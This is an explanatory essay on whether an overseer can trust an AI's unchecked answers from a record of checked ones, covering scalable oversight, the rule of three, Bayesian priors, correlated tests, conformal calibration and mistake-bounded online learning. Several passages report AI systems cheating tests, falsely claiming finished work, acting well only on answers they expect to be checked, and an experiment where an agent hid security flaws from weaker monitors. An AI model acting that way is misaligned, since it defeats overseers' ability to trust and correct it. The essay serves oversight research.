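# Whether an overseer can learn to trust an AI's answers from checked history alone

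## What an overseer can and cannot check

People who use an AI system can check some of its answers and must decide whether to believe the others. A check compares an answer with something more dependable than the AI, such as a reference book, a calculation or an experiment. Users tend to judge the unchecked answers by the AI's track record, as they do with doctors and accountants. Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what a finite set of examples can establish about new cases, partly explains when this works.

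An overseer is the person or organisation that decides which of an AI's answers to act on. Suppose an overseer has checked 1,000 answers and found no errors. The overseer's checked history consists of those 1,000 questions, the AI's answers, and the overseer's finding on whether each answer was right. The AI then gives a million more answers. Some give the approved dose of a drug, which anyone with the manual can verify in a minute. Some state that a large program has no security flaw, which a specialist needs weeks to confirm. Others concern matters that nobody knows how to settle, such as how a more powerful AI would act in a situation too dangerous to stage.

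### Scalable oversight and the appeal of a track record

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the wider problem of supervising a system on tasks that the supervisor cannot do or judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills the task needs. The paper illustrates the problem with medical advice. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, has learned from more medical research than any clinician, but also from many outdated studies and uninformed posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from it without consulting a clinician or a medical book. Bowman and colleagues build on sandwiching, a test design that Cotra proposed in 2021.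 Non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied, and experts mark the result only afterwards. The researchers hope to find a method so dependable that non-experts could have "justified confidence" in the answers without an expert to mark them.

An older definition of the problem, from 2016, asks how to make good use of limited human oversight, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) recount in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They expect AI systems to produce more than people can read long before they produce work that experts cannot follow. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In the leading open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues analysed, reviewers wrote fewer comments per line as output grew. These figures concern software, where reviewers can also run tests, so they are better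 evidence that reviewers lack time to read than that they can no longer judge the work. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, treats the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the output as separate causes of the problem. Jan Leike says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate does not grow with them.

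Most proposed remedies give the overseer help. *Scalable Oversight*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, mentions groups of weaker AIs that supervise a stronger one, and debate, in which AIs argue against each other. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. Relying on a track record takes much less. The overseer does the checks once, can apply the result to any number of further answers, and doesn't need to know how the AI works inside.

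Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked a similar question about human specialists, which was how a layperson should decide which of them to trust. His criteria, as *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts* lists them, are the arguments that the experts and their rivals give, the consensus among experts, independent evidence that someone is an expert, any bias or personal stake, and the expert's track record. Several of these are less useful for judging an AI. Its arguments may be too hard for the overseer to follow, and agreement among several AIs is weak support if they make the same mistakes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn of this because AI systems often share training data and even internal parameters. The track record seems the easiest criterion to apply to an AI.

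*LLM verification* (Cunningham 2025) uses a small model to explain why readers rely on reputation. A reader cares about the quality q of a piece of work but sees only a signal s = q + p, where p is polish. As long as good work also tends to be polished, s is a reliable guide to q. Once language models make polish easy to produce, everyone's p is high, so s carries less information about q and the reader relies more on other signals, such as the author's reputation. If language models instead make q easier to observe directly, reputation matters less. Cunningham calls the model hasty, but it helps explain why an AI's record is most valuable to an overseer on questions that are hard to check directly. The record also contains the fewest answers to those questions, because it includes only answers that have been checked.

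### What it means to trust an answer

An overseer can trust a single answer, an error rate or a whole batch of, for example, a million answers. Trusting a single answer means thinking it is probably right, which may be enough for someone who wants to settle one question and can accept a small risk. Trusting an error rate means believing that the share of wrong answers across some population of questions is low, say below 1 in 1,000. A company that refunds customers for each mistake needs to know this rate. Trusting a batch means believing that none of its answers is wrong. Someone who runs a chemical plant on those answers needs this kind of trust, because one bad instruction could cause an explosion.

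An AI can be very likely to answer the next question correctly and still be almost certain to make a mistake somewhere in a million answers. Suppose it errs at random on 1 question in 10,000. Its next answer is then right with probability 99.99%, but a million answers will contain about 100 errors, and the chance that they contain none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For a 95% chance of a million correct answers, the AI could err at most about once in 20 million questions.

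An AI with a low error rate can still get the next answer wrong. Suppose it is right about every adult dose and wrong about every dose for newborns, and newborns make up 1 question in 10,000. Its error rate is then only 1 in 10,000, yet a nurse on a neonatal ward gets a wrong answer every time. The rate is an average over all questions, and the nurse's questions are all about newborns.

An overseer's confidence in the next answer doesn't determine the chance that a whole batch will be free of errors. One overseer might be 99% confident in the next answer because they believe the AI errs at random on one question in a hundred. Another might be equally confident because they are 99% sure the AI never errs, but see a 1% chance that someone has swapped the model and every new answer is false. Both expect an average of 10,000 errors in a batch of a million answers, but a flawless batch is practically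 impossible on the first overseer's beliefs and 99% likely on the second's.

Theoretical guarantees usually concern averages. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that continuing to train a system on the questions it receives in use gives only an average-case bound, so individual errors can still occur. Some scalable oversight protocols come with a proof that a property such as honesty holds in a fraction 1 − ε of cases, where ε is small. AISI lists as an open problem what to do in high-stakes settings, where one error among the remaining cases could cause large-scale harm.

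### Why a question goes unchecked

Some of the million answers are unchecked only because the overseer chose to check others. For example, the overseer could have looked up the dose of a common drug in a manual but didn't. If the overseer randomly chose which answers to check, these unchecked answers differ from the checked ones only by chance, so the record of checked answers is direct evidence about them.

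Other answers can be checked, but checking all of them would be too expensive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, observes that a trusted expert cannot affordably check every response at the scale of modern training, and looks for ways to use scarce expert time where it matters most. The effort a check takes depends heavily on the form of the answer. In Cunningham's examples, it is easy to verify that code passes a specific test, but much harder to verify that it meets its specification. A proof is also easier to verify if it is written in a formal language that a computer can read than if it is written for humans. An overseer who cannot pay specialists to examine 50,000 programs can still pay them to examine 20 drawn at random. The sample is smaller, but the record can still include answers of this kind.

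More checking doesn't help when the overseer has no way to find out whether an answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues separate crisp tasks, which have clear criteria of success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack them. Fuzziness alone doesn't prevent supervision, since people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. Supervision fails on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. Their main present-day example is judging whether a new AI system is safe. Researchers cannot put the system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes and must then judge how closely the substitutes resemble the real thing.

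An overseer who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones may not notice the problem. A panel of physicists in 1880 could have checked a thousand answers about the aether and marked them all correct, even though the aether does not exist. Training can make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a system that learns from human approval will make its remaining errors mostly where reviewers fail to see them. The 1,000 answers marked correct therefore support conclusions about truth only if the overseer could tell right from wrong on those questions.

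We can call a question checkable if the overseer can verify its answer at an acceptable cost, and uncheckable if verification is too expensive or no method exists. This division is coarse. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* (Nardo, 2026) compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing all birds into ravens and non-ravens. A commenter on the post considers expensive verification the kind most worth separating, because they expect AI to take over those tasks much sooner. Some questions also become checkable with time, as a weather forecast does once the day arrives.

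AI systems may do better on checkable questions than on the rest. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* proposes that how easy it is to train an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because training needs a quick and accurate signal of success. If that is right, a record of checkable questions covers the tasks the AI does best. Bowkis and colleagues report that misconduct appears to grow with difficulty. On coding tasks that nobody could complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Those tasks were impossible by design, so the percentages don't estimate how often models misbehave on ordinary hard questions. Nobody has a comparable figure for uncheckable questions, because measuring how well good performance carries over to a task requires a way to evaluate performance on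 it.

### The vocabulary of learning from examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces its subject with a person who tastes some papayas and wants to predict from colour and softness which others will be tasty. The tasted fruits are labelled examples. The learner uses them to produce a prediction rule, or hypothesis, that assigns a label to every possible fruit. The hypothesis class is the set of rules the learner will consider, for instance every rule of the form "tasty if the softness lies between these two values". For the overseer, the labelled examples are the checked answers, and the hypothesis class contains candidate descriptions of the AI or candidate trust rules.

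A trust rule specifies, for each question and answer, whether the overseer should believe the answer. For example, a homeowner might believe a plumber about pipes but ignore the plumber's views on wiring. Such a rule can fail by accepting a false answer or by rejecting a true one. Rejecting every answer avoids the first failure but makes the rule useless. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman accepts some loss of usefulness. He wants people to be able to rely on an answer whenever a method seems to have drawn one out of a model, even if the method leaves some questions unanswered.

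Probability enters when several hypotheses fit the evidence to different degrees. Imagine a drawer with 99 ordinary coins and one coin that has heads on both sides. Someone takes out a coin without looking. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before the evidence, here 1 in 100 for the two-headed coin. The coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that it gives to the evidence: 1 for the two-headed coin, and 1 in 1,024 for an ordinary one. The posterior probability, which takes the evidence into account, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses:

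0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.91.

Ten heads raised the probability that the coin is two-headed from 1% to 91%, and the same calculation applies to the overseer's record. The probability of 1,000 clean checks is 1 if the AI never errs, and 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004, if it errs at random on 1% of questions. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by roughly 23,000. But an AI that errs only on uncheckable questions would also pass every check, so the record doesn't change the odds between that AI and one that never errs.

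Many results assume independent draws from one distribution, which means that every draw comes from the same pool and no draw affects another. The overseer's 1,000 checks meet this assumption if a random procedure picked each question from the same pool as the new million. If the overseer checked whatever was easiest, those questions may not represent the new million, just as the top layer of a box of strawberries may not represent the rest if the seller put the best fruit there.

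A learning problem is realizable if one of the hypotheses in the class is exactly true, so that it determines every label. Shalev-Shwartz's *IML Lecture 2 bias-complexity tradeoff* contrasts this with an agnostic problem, in which the truth lies outside the class or no true rule exists, and the learner can aim only for an error within some margin of the best available rule's. Suppose a papaya's taste depends on its smell, but the shopper considers only rules about colour and softness. Two fruits can then look and feel the same but taste different, so no rule in the class is right about both. An overseer who considers only the hypotheses "always right" and "wrong at random" also faces an agnostic problem if the AI is wrong about newborns and right about everything else.

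### The question in exact form

The checked history is a list of triples (q, a, v), where q is a question, a is the AI's answer, and v is the overseer's finding, which is "right" in all 1,000 cases. The problem is to determine for which new pairs (q, a) outside the list the checked history alone justifies belief in the answer, and under what assumptions. "Alone" means that the overseer uses neither an inspection of the AI's internal workings nor any argument the AI gives for its answer. Whether belief is justified also depends on which of the three meanings of trust is intended, because a record that supports belief in the next answer may fall far short of supporting belief in a million answers.

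Taylor (2016) posed a closely related problem, inductive ambiguity identification, which is how to train a system to detect the cases that its training data leave highly under-determined and to notify people of them. Some assumption has to come from outside the data. *Understanding Machine Learning (II)*, a commentary on the papaya textbook, gives the extreme case, in which every way of labelling the fruits is possible and equally likely, so the labels of the tasted ones carry no information about the others. An overseer can vouch for some assumptions more than others. It is hard to establish from outside whether the hypothesis class contains the truth about an AI, but the overseer can ensure that the checked questions are random draws by numbering all the checkable questions and letting a random number generator choose.

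## What a clean record of random checks proves

Suppose a random number generator picks 1,000 questions from the pool of checkable questions, and the overseer finds that the AI answered all of them correctly. This result limits how often the AI can be wrong across the whole pool, including the questions nobody checked. Drug researchers and software engineers use the same reasoning to interpret a run of tests without a failure.

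### The 3/n limit

Let e be the AI's true error rate, the share of questions in the pool that it answers wrongly. The AI answers a randomly chosen question correctly with probability 1 − e, so n independent random checks find no errors with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. An AI that errs on 1% of questions almost never passes 1,000 checks, but one that errs on 0.1% passes 37% of the time, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence against an error rate as low as 0.1%.

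Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, work out the limit for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They find the rate e at which a clean result in n patients would have only a small probability α. Solving (1 − e)ⁿ = α gives e = 1 − α^(1/n). For α = 0.05 this is close to 3/n, because (1 − e)ⁿ is roughly exp(−en) when e is small, and exp(−3) is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three and describe 3/n as a 95% upper limit, meaning that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of samples would come out clean. The 95% describes the sampling procedure, whereas the probability that this particular AI has a rate below 3/n also depends on what the overseer believed beforehand.

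Even a small clean sample can be good evidence against a high error rate. In Carter and Woolson's example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and all keep their hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%.

Certifying a low error rate takes far more checks. The overseer's 1,000 clean checks give an upper limit of 0.3%, which allows about 3,000 errors in the next million answers. Certifying a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean checks, three times the number of answers the overseer hoped not to check. Even at that rate, a batch of a million answers has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. For a 95% chance of no errors in the batch, the rate would have to be about one in 20 million, which takes about 60 million clean checks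 to certify.

### Laplace's rule and the zero-prior problem

To give a probability that the next answer is right, the overseer needs a prior over error rates. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed one in 1774, when he treated every success rate θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, go through the derivation. Averaged over all values of θ, the probability of n right answers in a row is

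∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

After n right answers in a row, the probability that the next answer is also right is the probability of n + 1 in a row divided by the probability of n in a row, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 clean checks, this is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. The same method gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that the next m answers are all right. For the next million answers, this is 1,001/1,001,001, or about 0.1%.

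Given the same record, the next answer is thus 99.9% likely to be correct, but the next million almost certainly contain a mistake. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan pointed this out in 1847. If 100 cases have all turned out one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest turning out the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar result for running time in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, someone with no prior knowledge of it should give it a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 hours without a failure.

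With Laplace's prior, an overseer can also never come to believe that the AI is always right. The prior spreads probability evenly over a continuous range, so every exact value, including θ = 1, has probability zero. No evidence can raise that probability, since zero times any likelihood is zero. Mathematicians have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for all even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but Wagenmakers and colleagues note that the conjecture would still have probability zero under a uniform prior.

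The overseer can settle for a weaker claim, such as "the AI errs on fewer than 1 question in 1,000". Laplace's prior gives this claim a probability of 0.1% before any checks and 63% after 1,000 clean ones. The overseer can instead give "always right" some probability from the start, as the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane did in 1932. An AI that is always right passes n checks with probability 1, and one with an unknown success rate passes them with probability 1/(n + 1). A clean record therefore multiplies the odds of "always right" by n + 1. If the overseer starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then 1,000 clean checks raise the odds to 1,001 to 9, a probability of about 99%. The chance that the next million answers are all correct is then also about 99%, compared with 0.1% under Laplace's rule.

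### What the prior assumes

That jump depends both on the initial 10% and on the assumption that, if the AI is imperfect, every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Under that assumption, an imperfect AI gets half its answers wrong on average, and a few checks are enough to rule out an AI that bad. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general formula, in which a number α sets how good the imperfect AI is likely to be. Its expected error rate is 1/(α + 1), and n clean checks multiply the odds that the AI is always right by n/α + 1. The table applies the formula to an overseer who starts at 10% and makes 1,000 clean checks.

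| Expected error rate if the AI is imperfect | Odds of "always right" multiplied by | Final belief in "always right" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,001 | 99% |
| about 1 in 100 | 11 | 55% |
| about 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 18% |
| about 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 11% |

A developer who tests an AI before release has usually removed the frequent errors already, so the lower rows are the realistic ones. In those rows, 1,000 more clean checks add little evidence that the AI is perfect.

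Engineers who distrust any single prior can look for the worst one they can't rule out. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculates the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that a collection of priors allows. That probability can be low. Suppose the overseer is 10% sure that the AI is perfect and doesn't know how often it errs if it isn't. An AI that errs once in 100,000 answers would pass 1,000 checks 99% of the time, but would almost certainly make a mistake in the next million answers. If the overseer assigns the other 90% to this error rate, a clean record raises its confidence that the AI is perfect from 10% to only 10.1%.

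High confidence must therefore come mostly from evidence the overseer had before the checks. Littlewood and Strigini consider engineers who want a program with an even chance of running a million hours without failure but can test it for only 1,000 hours. They find that the engineers must essentially believe the program is that reliable before testing starts. That belief could come from the developer's earlier products. If five earlier models all proved reliable enough, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/7 that the sixth will too. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this kind of estimate optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

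### Correlated checks and missed errors

An old objection to Laplace's rule is that it gives a 10-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance. Rathmanner and Hutter answer that the rule doesn't apply here, because we know a lot about ageing and because the years of a life are not independent trials. An overseer's checks can also violate these assumptions, in ways that are harder to notice.

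The sample has to be random. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in use. Random selection makes the checked questions representative of the overseer's list, but that list excludes questions that nobody can check.

The errors must also be independent, so that once e is known, the result of one check gives no information about another. Errors that cluster by topic don't violate this if the overseer draws each question separately from the whole pool. But the results can still be correlated if all 1,000 checks take place on one day, when the AI's search tool happens to be working. They can also be correlated if the overseer saves effort by picking 20 conversations at random and checking 50 answers in each, because an AI that misreads a conversation may get most of its answers there wrong.

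Survey statisticians measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of independent checks that would estimate the error rate equally precisely. If every pair of checks has correlation r, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With n = 1,000 and r = 0.01, the effective sample size is 1,000/10.99, or about 91. The limit on the error rate rises from 0.3% to roughly 3.3%, which allows 33,000 errors in the next million answers. More checks of the same kind barely help, because the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, here 100. For the 20 conversations, only answers within the same conversation are correlated, so 50 replaces n in the denominator. A correlation of 0.2 within conversations then gives an effective sample size of about 93. These limits are approximate, because the formula describes the precision of an average, while the chance of a clean record depends on how the errors cluster.

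Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model the clustering with two probabilities: x, that software fails a given test, and λ, that it fails the next test after failing one. If λ = x, the tests are independent, and the probability of n clean tests is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability of n clean tests is 1 − x for any n. In that case, if x is 10%, the software has a 90% chance of passing a million tests in a row.

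Salako and Zhao applied the model to a target failure probability of below 1 in 10,000, taken from Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station. They imagined assessors with a 5% suspicion that the tests were positively correlated, and calculated the lowest confidence that the software met the target consistent with the assessors' beliefs. This confidence rose with the first clean tests, then fell towards zero. A very long clean run is improbable for any software that fails independently at a fixed rate, even a rate that meets the target. The run is much more probable if the tests were too easy or the checker overlooked failures, so the assessors' belief shifts towards those explanations.

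This fall is a worst case and depends on a prior that assigns zero probability to flawless software. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which doubts about independence matter much less once the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults. A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), advises assessors to gather enough other evidence before testing, because if that evidence is weak, more clean runs can increase doubt.

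A checker who misses errors weakens the limit even when the checks are independent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a study reports none. If each check catches a wrong answer with probability d, a clean record limits only d × e, so the limit on e becomes 3/(dn). If checkers miss half of all errors, the overseer's limit doubles to 0.6%.

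### Changing questions and foreseeable checks

The 3/n limit applies to the pool the overseer sampled. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another.

The AI that gets only newborn doses wrong has an error rate of 0.01% when 1 in 10,000 questions is about a newborn. If a children's hospital adopts it and 1 in 100 questions is about a newborn, the error rate rises to 1%, although the AI has not changed. If no kind of question becomes more than k times as common, the error rate can grow at most k-fold. With k = 10, the overseer's upper limit on the error rate would rise from 0.3% to 3%. No such k exists if the new questions include a kind that was absent from the old pool.

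Updates to the AI raise a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini observe that trying to fix a program can introduce a new fault that makes it arbitrarily worse. They see no way to regain confidence except another long run without a failure. An overseer whose supplier replaces the model every few months may never finish 1,000 checks on one version.

The limit also assumes that the AI cannot tell which answers the overseer will check. An AI that could tell might take care over those answers and be careless or dishonest about the rest. The 1,000 clean checks would then be evidence only of how it behaves when checked. Language models can sometimes recognise a test, so the overseer cannot take this assumption for granted.

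Random auditing largely removes this problem within a batch. The AI answers every question before a random number generator picks the answers to check. The questions therefore can't reveal which answers will be checked, and every wrong answer has the same chance of selection whatever the AI's motives. If the overseer checks a share f of the batch, the probability that k wrong answers all escape selection is about (1 − f)ᵏ. An audit of 10,000 answers out of a million has a 95% chance of including at least one of 300 errors. If there is only one error, the same audit misses it 99% of the time, and the overseer would have to check 950,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding it. Auditing this batch also gives no protection in the next one if the AI can tell that the audits have stopped.

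### Conformal calibration

Conformal methods use past errors to set a margin or a level of caution that keeps future errors below a chosen rate. The basic version assumes exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence, which means that every ordering of the questions is equally likely. Cards from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, since an ace on top makes an ace in second place less likely.

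If the 1,000 checked questions and one new question are exchangeable, and exactly one of the 1,001 answers is wrong, the wrong answer is equally likely to be any of them. The probability that the overseer sees 1,000 right answers and then receives a wrong one is therefore at most 1/1,001. This bound assumes only exchangeability and requires no prior, but it applies to the probability of both events together, as judged before the checks begin. Once the record has come out clean, the probability that the new answer is wrong could be higher.

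Conformal prediction extends the argument to answers that can be wrong by degrees. Suppose an AI forecasts delivery times, and the overseer has measured the errors of 999 past forecasts. If the forecasts are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are ranked by size. If the 950th smallest past error is two hours, the overseer can attach a margin of two hours to the next forecast, and the actual delivery time will fall within the margin at least 95% of the time. That figure is an average over all deliveries, so forecasts that are nearly perfect in cities could still be useless in the mountains.

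Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a version that needs no exchangeability. An AI agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default. Weaker AIs score each action, and a penalty Δ measures how far those scores differ from their scores for the default. The system picks the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score and λ is the level of caution. After each step, it observes the harm ℓ (in the simplest case, 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one) and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the target rate of harm and η is a step size.

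The level of caution, λ, therefore rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a harmless one. Once λ is high enough, the system always picks the default, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless, so λ cannot keep rising. The total change in λ equals η times the difference between the actual number of harms and the target number. Because λ has a ceiling, the number of harms can exceed the target only by a constant, and the excess per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. The argument works for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary.

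Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, and half the time the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch, and each instance saw only four other files from the project. The researchers also ran a second test on a text game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical moves. They counted an unethical move as a violation only if the player could have avoided it.

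| Target rate | Flawed patches accepted | Violations in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | not tested |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 17.0% | not tested |
| 25% | 21.0% | not tested |

Without oversight, the rates were 55.0% for flawed patches and 21.5% for violations. The largest gap between a rate and its target was 4 percentage points, with the rate below the target. Overman and Bayati attribute the excess over the game's 5% target to the game's short length of 100 steps, over which the constant still affects the rate. In the programming test, caution reduced the share of problems solved to 14.3% at the 5% target, compared with 29.0% without oversight and 12.0% if the system always chose the default.

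The measured rates match the targets well, but the system learned the truth after every step, because the researchers had planted the flaws and knew which patches contained them. If an overseer checks 1,000 answers and then stops, the feedback ends and λ no longer responds to new errors. Overman and Bayati prove that delays and random noise in the feedback do limited damage, but they acknowledge that in practice feedback is often infrequent or comes from a fallible judge. If the judge always overlooks one kind of harm, the system can keep its measured rate on target while that harm continues.

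### Rare and costly errors

An AI's error rate can be low even when a few errors cause most of the damage. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs $10, and a rare one, such as an instruction that destroys a factory, costs $100 million. If the AI makes the rare mistake once in 100,000 answers, it adds $1,000 to the average cost of an answer. Yet 1,000 random checks will miss that mistake 99% of the time. The 3/n limit cannot rule it out, because the limit treats all errors alike, whatever they cost. Overman and Bayati likewise consider their method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and recommend monitoring individual actions separately.

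Safety engineers have the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The faults responsible can cause errors very rarely. In data on some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

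An overseer can do better by choosing which answers to check. If 1 in 10,000 questions is about newborns, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none of them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups such as an age group. The n in 3/n counts only checks within that group, so 1,000 clean checks of newborn doses put an upper bound of 0.3% on the error rate for those doses. A nurse on a neonatal ward may find even that too high. But a million answers include only about 100 on newborn doses, and the overseer can check them all.

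## Learning when to trust, one question at a time

The 3/n limit applies only to the pool from which the overseer drew the checked questions, and the questions people ask an AI keep changing. Online learning theory doesn't assume such a pool. Questions arrive one at a time, in any order, and an opponent who knows the overseer's method may even choose them. The overseer reads each answer, predicts whether it is right, and then finds out. Believing a false answer and rejecting a true one both count as mistakes.

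Instead of random sampling, the theory assumes realizability, meaning that one of the trust rules in the overseer's hypothesis class accepts all of the AI's right answers and none of its wrong ones.

### Three kinds of convergence

The overseer's predictions could improve in the long run in three senses. With finite mistakes, the overseer makes only a limited number of wrong predictions, however many questions arrive. With a vanishing error rate, the share of wrong predictions tends to zero. With a known safe date, the overseer can eventually tell that no more mistakes will follow.

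A vanishing error rate is the weakest of these. An overseer who went wrong on questions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 1,000 mistakes in the first million questions and a million in the first trillion. The error rate would fall from 0.1% to 0.0001%, but the mistakes would never stop. A company that refunds customers for errors could accept that. Someone who runs a chemical plant on the AI's answers needs to know a date after which there will be no more mistakes, because even an overseer who makes only one mistake in total may not know whether it has happened yet.

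### Halving a list of trust rules

Suppose every question has a difficulty from 1 to 1,024, and the AI is right up to some limit and wrong beyond it. The overseer doesn't know the limit, so there are 1,024 possible trust rules, one for each limit. A method called halving finds the true rule by majority vote.

For a question of difficulty 600, the 425 rules with a limit of 600 or more accept the AI's answer, and the other 599 reject it. The overseer follows the majority and rejects the answer. If the answer turns out to be right, the overseer has made a mistake, but can cross out the 599 rules that rejected it. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, because the majority was wrong, and the true rule always survives. Ten halvings reduce 1,024 rules to one, so the overseer makes at most ten mistakes.

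With a list of N rules, the overseer would make at most log₂ N mistakes, so doubling the list raises that limit by only one. With a million rules, the overseer would make at most 19 mistakes.

Halving limits the number of mistakes but doesn't show when the last one will happen. If the first million questions all have a difficulty of 300 or less and the AI answers them correctly, 725 rules remain. If the next question has difficulty 500, most of those rules accept the answer, so the overseer believes it, though it may be wrong. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) observe in *Knows What It Knows* that the error rate still tends to zero, because the total number of mistakes is limited while the number of questions isn't. LessWrong's *Reliable prediction* describes most guarantees of this type as too weak where one mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe.

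An overseer who can choose the questions can get a known safe date. The overseer asks a question of difficulty 513, checks the answer, and crosses out half the rules whatever the result. Nine more such checks identify the AI's limit exactly, and the overseer can then trust every answer up to that limit. With random sampling, the overseer needed about 60 million clean checks to be confident in a batch of a million answers. Ten checks are enough only because the overseer assumes that all the AI's errors lie above a single level of difficulty.

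### Littlestone dimension

Some lists of rules are easier to learn than their length suggests. Suppose the overseer knows that the AI is wrong on exactly one of 1,024 topics. There are again 1,024 rules, but now the overseer can believe every answer until one proves false. That answer reveals the bad topic, so the overseer makes only one mistake.

The Littlestone dimension measures this difficulty exactly. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) explains it with a tree. Each branching point is a question, with one branch for "the AI's answer is right" and one for "the answer is wrong". Every path from top to bottom must agree with at least one rule in the class. To force mistakes, an opponent asks the question at the top, waits for the overseer's prediction, declares the opposite to be true, and follows that branch to the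 next question. The overseer makes a mistake at every level, and the findings still fit one of the rules. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path has the same length.

Littlestone proved in 1987 that the best deterministic method makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case. For each question, the overseer compares the set of rules that would survive if the answer were right with the set that would survive if it were wrong, and predicts the outcome whose set has the larger dimension. If both sets had the same dimension as the current class, joining their trees under this question would make a tree one level deeper than the class allows. So at least one set has a smaller dimension than the current class, and a mistake always leaves the overseer with a set whose dimension is smaller.

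The definition also works for infinite classes, though the dimension may then be infinite. For example, if difficulty can be any number between 0 and 1, an opponent can always ask a question between the hardest one the AI has got right and the easiest one it has got wrong. The mistakes then never need to end, so no mistake bound holds for every possible order of questions. The same class is easy to learn under random sampling. After 1,000 random checks, the questions in that gap make up only about 0.2% of the pool on average.

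### Asking for a check instead of guessing

An overseer who cannot tolerate any mistakes can refuse to guess. Li and colleagues define a type of learner that "knows what it knows". On each question, it must either predict correctly or answer "I don't know". Answering "I don't know" triggers a check, and the overseer learns the truth only on those rounds. One wrong prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the number of checks must stay below a fixed limit.

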